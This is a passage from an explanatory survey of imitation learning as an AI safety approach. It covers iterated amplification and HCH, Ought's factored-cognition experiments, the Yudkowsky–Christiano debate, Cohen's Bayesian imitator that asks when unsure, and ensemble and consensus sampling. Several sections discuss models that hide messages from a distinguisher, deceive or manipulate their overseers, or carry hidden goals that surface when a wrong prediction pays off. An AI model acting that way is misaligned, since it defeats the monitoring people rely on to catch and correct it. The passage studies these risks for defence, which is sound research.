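The network computes each factor directly by assigning probabilities that add up to 1 across all possible next tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer receive probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09, and its log loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. For an answer of a thousand tokens, the sum has a thousand terms. The retrodiction score can therefore be computed exactly for long text, without searching for hidden structures or relying on an estimate. The model can also generate text by drawing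 one token at a time from the same probabilities.

This settled how to compute the score, but not whether a model can always achieve a good one. Suppose a person picks two large primes and writes their product, followed by the primes themselves. A model working from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, which the person never had to do. Here the extension would help, because the system could read the primes off the end of the finished text and treat them as the hidden structure. Left-to-right models can get a similar benefit if the training text puts the working before the result. Most writing turned out to be predictable enough for left-to-right models to write long, fluent text, so the worry about computation was less serious in practice than it looked in 2016. Arbital's theoretical objection still holds, because there is no general guarantee that if a behaviour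 is easy to imitate, a model that provably gives it high probability is easy to build.

The factorization carries over the protection against hidden messages, but only while log loss is the training objective. It doesn't provide an absolute test of quality, because even when designers know a language model's loss to many decimal places, they can't tell how much of it comes from the person's own variability. Asking the person the same question a thousand times wouldn't measure this well, since they would remember their earlier answers. Designers can train on log loss and then examine samples, which restores the distinguisher's advantage without training the model to fool it. They will catch the invalid Sudoku grids this way, but like the distinguisher, a person reading samples can't detect encrypted messages.

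### A guarantee on new questions

A low average loss also falls well short of what Taylor and colleagues wanted, which was a guarantee that, after a certain period, "the system makes zero significant mistakes". They considered 95% accuracy insufficient where a single error could do great damage. A system that makes a significant mistake once in 10,000 answers will still make about a hundred in a million.

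They knew of a method, called "Knows What It Knows" learning, that could give such a guarantee in simple cases. Suppose a system starts with ten candidate models of a person who always answers the same question in the same way, and one of the ten is exactly right. The system answers only when all the remaining candidates agree, and otherwise asks the person. Every time it asks, it can discard at least one wrong candidate, so it asks at most nine times and never answers wrongly. But efficient versions existed only for simple families of candidates. The guarantee also requires one of the candidates to be correct. Foster and colleagues' theorem has the same condition, and a network copying a person probably doesn't meet it.

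New questions may also differ from the ones the model was trained on. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a later post on the Alignment Forum's sister site, considers training a model on questions that people can answer and then using it on questions that they can't. It warns that such a model may keep giving "human-like" answers even when it has learned enough to give better ones. This would be success by the standard of 2016, when the task was to answer as a particular person would, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted to use the system for questions beyond that person's knowledge.

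MIRI made little progress on this part of its agenda. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) expected "modest progress" from Taylor and four other researchers, but said that breakthroughs were hard to predict in such a new programme. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rated 2016 progress on error tolerance, the category in which MIRI had placed robust human imitation, at 1 out of 5. MIRI had predicted a 3, and it predicted another 1 for 2017. The category also covers several other topics, so the rating doesn't measure progress on imitation alone. By then Taylor was working with colleagues on a different danger, that idealized prediction methods might produce "misaligned subagents".

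## Imitating a person who has AI assistants: iterated amplification

Christiano's suggestion that an imitator could outdo people if its demonstrator had AI help grew into a full training method. Suppose a model has learned to answer questions as Hugh would. It works faster than Hugh, and he can run many copies at once, so he can give them parts of a hard question and combine their answers. This takes longer and uses more computation than asking the model directly, but the answers should be better. A new model then learns to imitate those better answers, Hugh gets copies of the new model as his assistants, and the cycle repeats. Giving Hugh a team of assistants is the amplification step, and training a model on the team's answers is the distillation step. The method is called iterated distillation and amplification, or iterated amplification for short.

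DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop, but the rules of Go determine who wins. In iterated amplification, the only standard is Hugh's judgement about how to split up a question and what to conclude from the answers.

### One question, two rounds

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's quick judgement may be far off, and data on how such systems turn out take about ten years to arrive. Suppose Hugh asks three sub-questions whenever he has assistants, and a first model, M₀, has already learned to answer as he does without them.

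| Question | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which design is better? | Hugh, after reading the three answers below | Hugh, after reading the three answers below |
| Which is more useful? | A copy of M₀, as Hugh would answer alone | A copy of M₁, as Hugh would answer after asking about routes, capacity and delays |
| Which costs less? | A copy of M₀, as Hugh would answer alone | A copy of M₁, as Hugh would answer after asking about construction, maintenance and how to weigh present costs against later ones |
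| What could go wrong? | A copy of M₀, as Hugh would answer alone | A copy of M₁, as Hugh would answer after asking what the risks are, how likely and how serious |

In round 2, the copies of M₁ answer on their own. During round 1, Hugh also answered questions about cost with the help of three copies of M₀, and M₁ learned to produce that team's answers in a single step. For this to work, the training questions have to include the sub-questions that will come up later, as well as the questions people care about for their own sake.

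If the copies are perfect, the answer in round 1 is as good as one from four Hughs, one at the top and three below him. The answer in round 2 is as good as one from thirteen, since each of the three now has three more below him. After n rounds the number of Hughs is (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2, which is 88,573 for ten rounds, and Hugh himself still asks only three questions. Dividing the work doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and his co-authors pointed out that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something better to learn from.

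Christiano had already defined the limit of this process in January 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky had suggested. If Amp(M) stands for Hugh working with copies of a model M, HCH is the point at which another round changes nothing:

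M = Amp(M).

Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition then available of a person's enlightened judgement. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching HCH would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. A version built from a real predictor can't be more capable than that predictor, and Christiano guessed it would probably be less capable. He also thought that the more guarded Hugh is about what he asks and believes, the safer the system is likely to be and the less it can accomplish.

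The method doesn't require imitation. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that in many important applications they would instead use the team to define a reward and train the model to maximize it. Hubinger calls the version that uses only imitation "imitative amplification". The original argument for imitation applies only to this version, because its training doesn't reward the model for finding answers that merely impress Hugh.

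### Five tasks without a person

The 2018 experiments tested whether the loop works at all when nobody supplies correct answers. In one of the five tasks, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to give an item's position after as many as 63 shuffles. A short program replaced Hugh. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, the program queried the model for the position after 10, then queried it again for where an item starting from there would land after 10 more.

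At first the model answers at random. But the program can work out the result of two or three shuffles without the model, by looking up single shuffles, and the model learns to copy those answers. The program can then use the model to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on until the model answers questions about 63 directly. The other tasks were evaluating chains of assignments, adding up a function over patterns with wildcards, finding distances in a network, and finding which labelled point belongs to the same tree as a given point.

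The method learned to solve all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training required tens of millions of such answers. Amplification required consulting the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers, and then did most of the splitting and combining itself. The smaller number of consultations matters if the program is standing in for a person, whose time is expensive. Amplification about doubled the computation per question.

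The tests also showed how errors pass from one level to the next. The model was always a little less accurate than the team it was copying, and the team was a little less accurate on hard questions than the model was on the easier questions the team used to answer them. For example, if the model is right about 10 shuffles 99% of the time, a team that needs two such answers in a row gets 20 shuffles right about 98% of the time. In these tasks, the losses in accuracy stayed small enough for training to succeed.

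But each task had a known way of splitting it up that always works, so the results don't show whether people can split up the questions they care about. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person might separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two could interact, then split these into smaller questions, down to whether a single line in a log looks suspicious. OpenAI planned to try the method with an actual person but had not yet done so, because that introduced complications.

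### Can people work on a question they can't see?

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each of which someone can do without knowing the rest. Amplification depends on this idea because it is much easier to collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes than of what a person does in ten years. Ought, a nonprofit research group, tested factored cognition with people and no machine learning.

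In autumn 2018, Ought had volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier programmers, then passed them on. A typical puzzle would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. The longest chain had 41 programmers, and a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Programmers did best when the person before them had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

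This is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players were inexperienced, most puzzles got little attention, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. The players also worked one after another on a shared document, whereas amplification splits a question into a tree of separate subquestions.

Ought (2020) came closer to that tree in an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and not the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

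Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments that had sub-claims, the group accepted 11 claims under the best settings, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. It was therefore right about 34 of the 49, or 69%, compared with 51% if it had rejected everything.

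Even that modest result depended on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data: how to combine the judges' estimates, and how high the combined estimate had to be to accept a claim. With two other reasonable settings, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also could not show that arguments with sub-claims did better than arguments with quotations alone, the most important comparison for amplification.

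One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review would have known this, since one of them is a college graduate. But the judges saw only pieces of the review, and the context was spread through the text, so no short quotation made it clear. Ought hoped that bigger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help.

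*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the work as a way to learn whether amplification and related schemes are viable. In a later comment there, the researcher Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. By December 2020, Ought was offering a research assistant based on the language model GPT-3. LessWrong's *Ought* page, which lists posts about the group, includes none on a larger version of the film-review experiment.

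Companies and production lines show that people can split up a great deal of work. Amplification requires more, because the sub-questions must themselves split into easier ones at every level. One important piece that can't be split may spoil the answer, and the experiments were too small to show how often that happens.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the scheme would fail, and Christiano answered point by point. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about the starting idea. If a system copies a person exactly, he wrote, its outputs have the same properties as the person's and no others. Ordinary training can't guarantee this. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would never write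 a program that sent such signals.

His doubts began with inexact copies, whose safety depends on how they differ from the original. A copy that behaves just like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would probably still be safe, but one that people merely can't tell from Christiano could do any harm that people can't detect.

Near-perfect copies bring back MIRI's worry that copying an expert can be harder than doing the expert's job. In Yudkowsky's example, building a program that beats Shūsaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. So an AI that could copy people faithfully enough would already be extremely powerful, and its designers would need some other way to trust it before using it to build the safe system.

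Checking the predictor against real people might take far too long, because each comparison requires a person to think for a day. Yudkowsky imagined a team that exchanges a quadrillion messages and gives a corrupted answer if a billion of them, one in a million, are bad. An untrustworthy predictor could reserve a millionth of its probability for bad messages and otherwise predict people perfectly. Its log loss on each comparison would then be about a millionth higher than an honest predictor's. A million comparisons would shift the odds against it by a factor of only e, or 2.7. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take about 7 million, and Yudkowsky thought 14 million might be necessary if there were a million predictors to choose from.

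Yudkowsky also denied that a team of good people has to be good. If kind people each carry out one step of a computer program that none of them understands, their kindness has no effect on what the program does. He asked how Hugh's team could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus if its members start with arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stop. If the team did so by blindly following a larger procedure, its members couldn't tell whether the result was being used for good or evil. And if the team as a whole became much cleverer than its members and tried to win their approval, he expected it to manipulate them.

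This makes inexact copying more dangerous with each round, because the second model imperfectly imitates a team of imperfect copies, and the third model imitates a team made of copies of the second. Yudkowsky wanted reasons to think that goodness survives both steps, but saw none.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed with much of this. He didn't expect perfect imitation to be possible and wasn't relying on it. He thought systems go wrong because some process inside them searches for the wrong thing, so he wanted to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that don't create one, and repeat. He accepted that a team of well-meaning agents could still end up running a harmful search. He thought the disagreement over whether they could become more capable without doing so was about how far thinking can be split up, and he hoped experiments would settle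 it.

Christiano relied on supervision by something smarter than the model, rather than on exact imitation. In each round, Hugh's team should be more capable than the model being trained, so it can inspect the model's reasoning as well as its answers and look for harmful side effects. Other methods would look for situations in which the model might behave very badly. Christiano called both of these hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He was less worried about the number of comparisons with real people, guessing that under plausible assumptions a fixed number per bad predictor would be enough. Yudkowsky could accept a twentyfold slowdown, but Christiano thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly make the method useless.

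He also had a lower standard for what the copies must preserve. A researcher who had argued the matter with him described this standard in terms of corrigible assistants, which accept correction and help people to correct them. The copies need to be useful, avoid catastrophes and leave Hugh able to fix their other mistakes. They needn't share all of his values or reproduce his judgement in detail, which leaves a lot of room for imperfect imitation.

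The two of them had tested this with a thought experiment in which humans try their hardest to be helpful, correctable assistants to aliens. Christiano thought the aliens could train us to do it safely. The other researcher at first doubted that we could learn enough about alien life to avoid disasters, but later partly came to agree, reasoning that there aren't very many ways to destroy a civilization and most are easy to recognize. The reply works only if correctability is stable, so that a slightly flawed assistant helps people remove its flaws. If small flaws tend to make an assistant less willing to accept correction, each distillation could make the flaws worse.

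Neither man persuaded the other. Yudkowsky kept recommending generous funding for Christiano, though he believed the plan could work only for someone who already had a safe superintelligence. His argument about exactness seems right, and Christiano in effect conceded it. The concession changes the case for the method a good deal, since the imitator was supposed to be safe because of what it copied, whereas amplification with inexact copies is safe only if the supervision works.

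### What a tree of people can learn

Hubinger, then at MIRI, assessed imitative amplification in 2020 and came to a similar view of where the difficulty lies. He thought HCH was a promising training goal, because people do all the thinking in it and designers can choose and instruct those people. He was less certain that training would produce a model that pursues this goal. The overseeing team is at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate, but the model may find a more efficient way to do what the team does and so become stronger than its overseers. Even a weaker model might deceive its overseers successfully if deception is easier to hide than to detect.

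He expected copying human language to be a practical way to train general decision-making, though not fine physical movement. How capable the resulting system would be depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. Hubinger suggested that this might fail for a problem that requires sudden insight, which a tree of people might be unable to reproduce.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, has a more specific reason to expect failure. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he writes that he never believed amplification would work very well, and that such systems would matter about as much to the problem of superintelligence as search engines do. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives part of his argument. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying a new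 branch of mathematics, if people have already written about that branch. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of study itself, because studying changes Joe's brain, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

No one in HCH has to study for years, but the people at the bottom of the tree can pass up only what they can write down, and those above must understand it in the time they have. Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't make progress, because it would have to read the books and its own notes afresh for every word it produced. Similarly, a student's notebook wouldn't save her younger self much of the work of learning the subject.

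A commenter replied that the notes could do more than this, because a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and each new explanation could build on the last. Another doubted that amplification is so limited, since GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from the FrontierMath collection. That result counts against broad claims that models with fixed parameters can't do new work. Its implications for amplification are less clear, because GPT-5.4 Pro learned from rewards as well as imitation.

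### Distillation without the person

Amplification could work with little of Hugh's time from the start. In the 2018 experiments, a model learned to predict how the program split questions. Hubinger notes that the model can take the human's place in the team for a fixed share of questions, or whenever it is confident. As that share grows, a machine gradually replaces Hugh as the demonstrator, retaining only what earlier rounds passed on from him.

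Distillation is now common without a person like Hugh at the start. A large or slow system produces answers, often after long reasoning, and a smaller or faster model learns to produce similar ones. This is technically imitation learning, but a person might not have given those answers, so the reason for expecting a copy to be safe no longer applies.

Some safety researchers want to use distillation anyway. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Redwood Research considers what developers could do with a powerful model they suspect of pursuing its own goals. They could train a much weaker model that they trust, or even an untrained one, on records of the powerful model at work, hoping to pass on its abilities without any bad goals. This might take a huge number of records, since they would have to show each important ability in use. Redwood Research rates such techniques mildly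 to moderately promising and thinks their low cost could make them surprisingly practical.

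## A Bayesian imitator that asks when unsure

Iterated amplification arranges copies of a person in a fixed tree. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen, who had defended plain imitation against Christiano's criticisms, suggested that developers could instead employ the copies like a company's staff. He wondered whether enough of them, running much faster than people, could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

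The training data would come from households. A group of people would live in a house with a computer and take turns responding to whatever appeared on the screen, while a system learned to predict what they typed. Copies of the household would then write code, monitor computers, make money and manage other copies. Cohen thought this might work better than a tree, because managers could move resources around and change how the copies communicate. He also worried that in amplification, once the real person mostly acts as a manager, nobody demonstrates lower-level tasks such as making a good spreadsheet.

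Cohen didn't know how many copies the plan needed. He was fairly sure that 7 billion would be enough, roughly one to watch each person on Earth, and thought he could perhaps be convinced that 1,000 would do. He expected real people to stay in control, because they would decide everything the copies saw and could reward them almost for free. He meant it as reassurance when he called this "a dictator's dream", but the researcher Wei Dai replied that such power might corrupt the people in charge.

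### A smaller target

Wei Dai's main objection was that imitations of people might arrive too late. There are far more ways to build a capable agent than to build an imitation accurate enough to be safe, so the imitation should take more data and computing power. An agent trained on rewards needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, but an imitator also has to copy their quirks and biases, because nobody knows which parts of a mind it can safely leave out.

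Cohen answered that the two problems are about equally hard. He argued that an agent that could take over the world has to model the world, including how people would respond to its plans, while an imitator has to model a household, including what the household knows about the world. If learning to predict people takes h steps of training, learning to take over the world should take h + d, where d is the steps needed to learn whatever else the agent must know. Cohen granted that learning from rewards takes much less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he thought that anyone trying to outwit humanity would need a good model of human strategy, and suggested that this might be where they really disagreed. Wei Dai suspected that an AI could work out how to kill everyone without such a model.

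Even if Cohen is right about h and d, the plan may not have enough workers. Suppose the careful team has f times the computing power of its most reckless rival. By Cohen's estimate, it could run about f human-level copies by the time the rival's agent becomes dangerous. A tenfold lead would therefore provide about ten copies, and the plan may need thousands. Cohen hoped for more, since training usually takes much more computation than running the result, and the copies could earn money to buy more computers. Wei Dai pointed out that the rival could also earn money this way, and sooner, with agents for jobs that don't require modelling people. Wei Dai remained "pretty skeptical", though no more than about other safety proposals, and thought the idea might deserve a place among them.

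### Giving each action its lowest plausible probability

In the same discussion, Cohen sketched a system that keeps learning while it works and hands control to the person it imitates whenever it expects to learn a lot from their choice. Otherwise it samples an action from the average of its models of that person, weighted by each model's probability. This limits KL(person ‖ system), but as the driver example showed, that divergence hardly penalizes the system for occasionally doing something the person would never do. If a model with 1% of the weight assigns a probability of 100% to a terrible act, the average assigns that act a probability of at least 1%.

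Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced the average with a minimum. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. The list can be infinite, and might contain every program below some limit on running time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. At each step, the imitator does the following:

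1. Multiply each model's prior weight by the probability it gave to everything the person has done so far, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose itself don't count as evidence.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
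3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the person to choose the action.

For step 2, suppose four models have weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With α = 0.2, the third model would need a weight of at least 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the imitator keeps only the first two. With α = 0.1, it also keeps the third. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious, and it asks more questions.

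Here is how steps 3 and 4 work when there are two plausible models and two actions:

| | Action a | Action b | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A third plausible model might give a and b a probability of 0.1 each and give 0.8 to a disastrous action c, to which the other two give zero probability. The imitator would then do a and b with probability 0.1 each and ask with probability 0.8. The third model would make the imitator ask often, but the imitator would never do c on its own. If the person answered with a, the third model's weight would fall by a factor of six relative to the first.

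The Bayesian imitator extends the "Knows What It Knows" method to people whose choices vary at random. A single choice by such a person rarely rules out a model of them, so the imitator gradually lowers the weights of models that predict poorly.

### What the theorem guarantees

As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than the person would. Asking can raise an action's total probability slightly, because the person may then choose that action. If the first model in the table is correct, the person does b with probability 0.4. With the imitator in charge, b happens with probability 0.44, because the imitator does b 40% of the time and asks 10% of the time, and the person does b in 40% of the cases where it asks. In general, if the chance of asking is θ, a step makes any action at most 1 + θ times as likely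 as it would be with the person in charge. Ten steps with θ = 0.1, followed by steps with no questions, would make any course of events at most 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely.

The general theorem has to allow for a θ that changes with events. Let B be any event within the first t steps, such as a disaster, and let p be its probability if the person chose every action. Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

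s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12) and x = t²s / 27p.

Then the probability that B happens under the imitator, with the true model always among those kept, is at most

t²s / [ log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)) ]³.

As p approaches 0, x grows without limit and the bound approaches 0. Events that are unlikely enough under the person therefore stay unlikely under the imitator, even though it begins knowing nothing about the person and can never restart. Earlier theory, including DAgger's, assumed that the learner can start the task again after a failure. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, someone handles a software company's clients by email and cannot reset a relationship that has gone wrong.

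The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w. As long as the person's choices follow the true model, the reciprocal of that model's weight doesn't rise on average, so it is unlikely ever to climb from its starting value of 1/w to 1/α, where the imitator would drop the model. If α is a thousandth of w, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 99.9%.

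The number s also limits how often the imitator asks. If θ_t is the chance of asking at step t, the expected total of θ_t³ over all time is at most s. The chance of asking must therefore shrink towards 0, though the questions may never stop. For example, a chance of 1/√t fits this limit and gives about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The fall in θ_t also limits the reverse divergence, KL(imitator ‖ person), which ordinary cloning can't measure from recordings. If the true model is always kept, the total divergence over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to 0.

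These bounds are very loose. In a favourable case with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, s is 960,000, and the bound on the chance of disaster falls below 1 only if the person's own chance of causing it is less than about 1 in 10⁹²³. The bound therefore puts no limit on the chance of a disaster that the person would cause once in a million tries. Cohen thought much tighter bounds were possible and asked for help finding them.

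The imitator did far better than this in a simulation. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients by deciding whether each restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature either always, two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee. Clients leave if their recommendations clearly don't fit. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, so the employee made about 4% of the recommendations. If all the models start with equal weight, s in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

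### What has to be true

The guarantee holds only if one of the imitator's models matches the demonstrator exactly. Otherwise, all the models may agree on something the person wouldn't do, and the imitator will do it without asking, because it asks only when its models disagree. Suppose every model treats a driver's habits as the same in all weather, and the imitator has seen the driver only on dry roads. The models' predictions will agree just as closely on ice, so the imitator will drive there as if the road were dry. Cohen and colleagues accepted that no computer model would match a person exactly. They thought it plausible that the guarantee would still hold if the best available model also made the bad events unlikely, but they didn't prove this.

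The designers also have to set α below the true model's prior weight, without knowing which model is true. Koen Holtman, commenting on the result, imagined ten billion models with equal weights. With α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of them and has probably dropped the true one. If those 10,000 all predict the same fatal action, the imitator takes it without asking. Cohen had replied to an earlier version of this example that wrong models lose their weight once they make wrong predictions. Holtman pointed out that this is too late if the mistake kills the person who would have corrected it.

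Someone must be available to answer at every step, and it must be safe to wait. A person can't take over a car in the half second before a crash, for example. The answers must also come from the policy the imitator is trying to learn. In the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that copies running much faster than people would do most of their work unseen, so the person stepping in would have no memory of it. Cohen suggested that the person could review the last hundred or so actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which uses this imitator as a starting point for reward training, says that the continuing need for oversight may be a significant drawback. The theorem also keeps an event unlikely only if it would be unlikely with this particular person in control, including in situations the person has never faced.

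The stronger results, including the bound on disasters, also require the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator took it. This condition would fail if, for example, a client objected to dealing with a machine.

Finally, the computation has to be ideal. The imitator must find every model with enough weight, because a model that the search misses can't affect whether the imitator asks. Limiting the running time of the programs makes this possible in principle, but there are far too many programs to check.

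### How many questions?

In February 2021, Cohen presented the theorem to safety researchers as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with goals of its own, which predicts people well until it could gain from a wrong prediction. Such a model can do little harm by itself here, because the imitator never gives an action more probability than the true model does.

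Christiano replied with a case in which this protection requires a huge number of questions. There are N models of a person who never acts at random, and N decisions. On one decision, every wrong model predicts the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts something else. On each of the others, a different wrong model differs from the rest. The imitator can't tell when the odd one out is the true model, so it has to ask about all N decisions. If the models start with equal weights, the true model's weight w is 1/N, so the imitator asks 1/w questions. For a realistic model of a person, Christiano guessed that w is less than 1 in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

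Cohen agreed that the method could do no better in this case and that his proven bound was worse. But he found the case preposterous as a description of real life, where he expected a typical observation to contradict at least half of the wrong models. At that rate, narrowing a million models down to one would take about 20 questions. Christiano accepted that learning would go quickly for a while, but said the safety argument would then depend on fast learning, which the theorem doesn't establish.

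Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier used a similar method for agents that learn from an adviser, sketched a way to ask fewer questions. Suppose the harmful models have a combined prior weight of at most ε, the true model has at least δ, and there are only two actions. The system acts when the models favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, because the harmful models have too little weight to account for the difference. It also acts when no remaining model favours the other action. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 15, whereas Christiano's case could take 1,000.

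Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for people who never act at random. But he thought that ε/δ, which depends on how much simpler a hostile model can be than an honest one, could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also expected efficient AI to run one model most of the time. Running enough models to notice every disagreement could multiply the computation needed by ε/δ.

### Ensembles of neural networks

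Evan Hubinger first objected that *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained that the Bayesian part was the process that selects among models. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from how real training differs from that process. Neural network training searches step by step and ends with one model that is easy to find, so the true model may never be available to give a different prediction.

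Kosoy proposed training several networks from different random starting points, or evolving a population of them, and asking the human when the networks disagree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, and apparently more so as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik raised the same worry. Cohen agreed with Mikulik and said he was claiming only a theoretical solution.

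Roboticists were already using a simpler version. A 2019 system called EnsembleDAgger trains several imitators and returns control to the demonstrator when they disagree too much or when their proposed action is too far from the demonstrator's. This made the robot more robust, but the designers have to choose how much disagreement to allow. *CubeDAgger* (2025) reports that this threshold is hard to set in advance and tends to be wrong. It therefore trains the imitators to keep their disagreement within chosen limits. That may make the signal easier to use, but the amount of disagreement then partly reflects the designers' choice, not just what the imitators have failed to learn.

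*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method for generative models that comes closer to the minimum rule, though it began as an extension of work on copyright protection. The method draws a candidate answer from one of several models chosen at random, and is more likely to accept it if the other models could also have produced it. The acceptance probability is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. After R failed attempts, the system declines to answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are or can recognize the harm.

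Consensus sampling can catch the hidden messages that defeated MIRI's distinguisher. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a 20-digit number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would let a message through a third of the time. Consensus sampling let none through, and it always produced a picture within four attempts. The test was easy, however, because the two honest sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the dishonest source gave its own picture a probability of 1.

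Separately trained language models may agree on very little, even when all are harmless. A long answer can be worded in so many ways that each model may give a tiny probability to what another would write. Cohen's imitator would have a similar problem if it worked token by token. If its models disagreed at every token as much as the two in the table, its chance of finishing a 100-token answer without asking would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

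*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that decides when to ask without using a posterior. It assumes that what the agent learns in one situation mostly carries over to similar ones, so the agent asks a mentor when a situation is too unlike any it has seen. The paper proves that, on average, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and its questions become rare, even when some mistakes are permanent. But the agent needs a reliable measure of similarity, and it learns much more slowly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. In n dimensions, the bound on its total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million steps in ten dimensions, that is about 534,000 before constant factors, or more than half a unit of reward per step.

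## Six arguments that an imitator could be catastrophic, and the replies

The Bayesian imitator is supported by a proof, but nobody can build it in full. A practical imitator is more likely to be a single neural network that never pauses to query a human. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that any system trained to imitate people, and advanced enough to do it well, would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

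Cohen and Hutter argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then let everyone die. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs to justify every step leading to it.

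One critic objected online that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so we have no data on what people would do with it, and some would surely use it to rule everyone else. This weakens the first half of the case more than the second, since a would-be dictator doesn't usually want everyone dead. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an imitator would cause extinction than to doubt that it would become a tyrant. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, mainly because he doubted it would give AI that much power.

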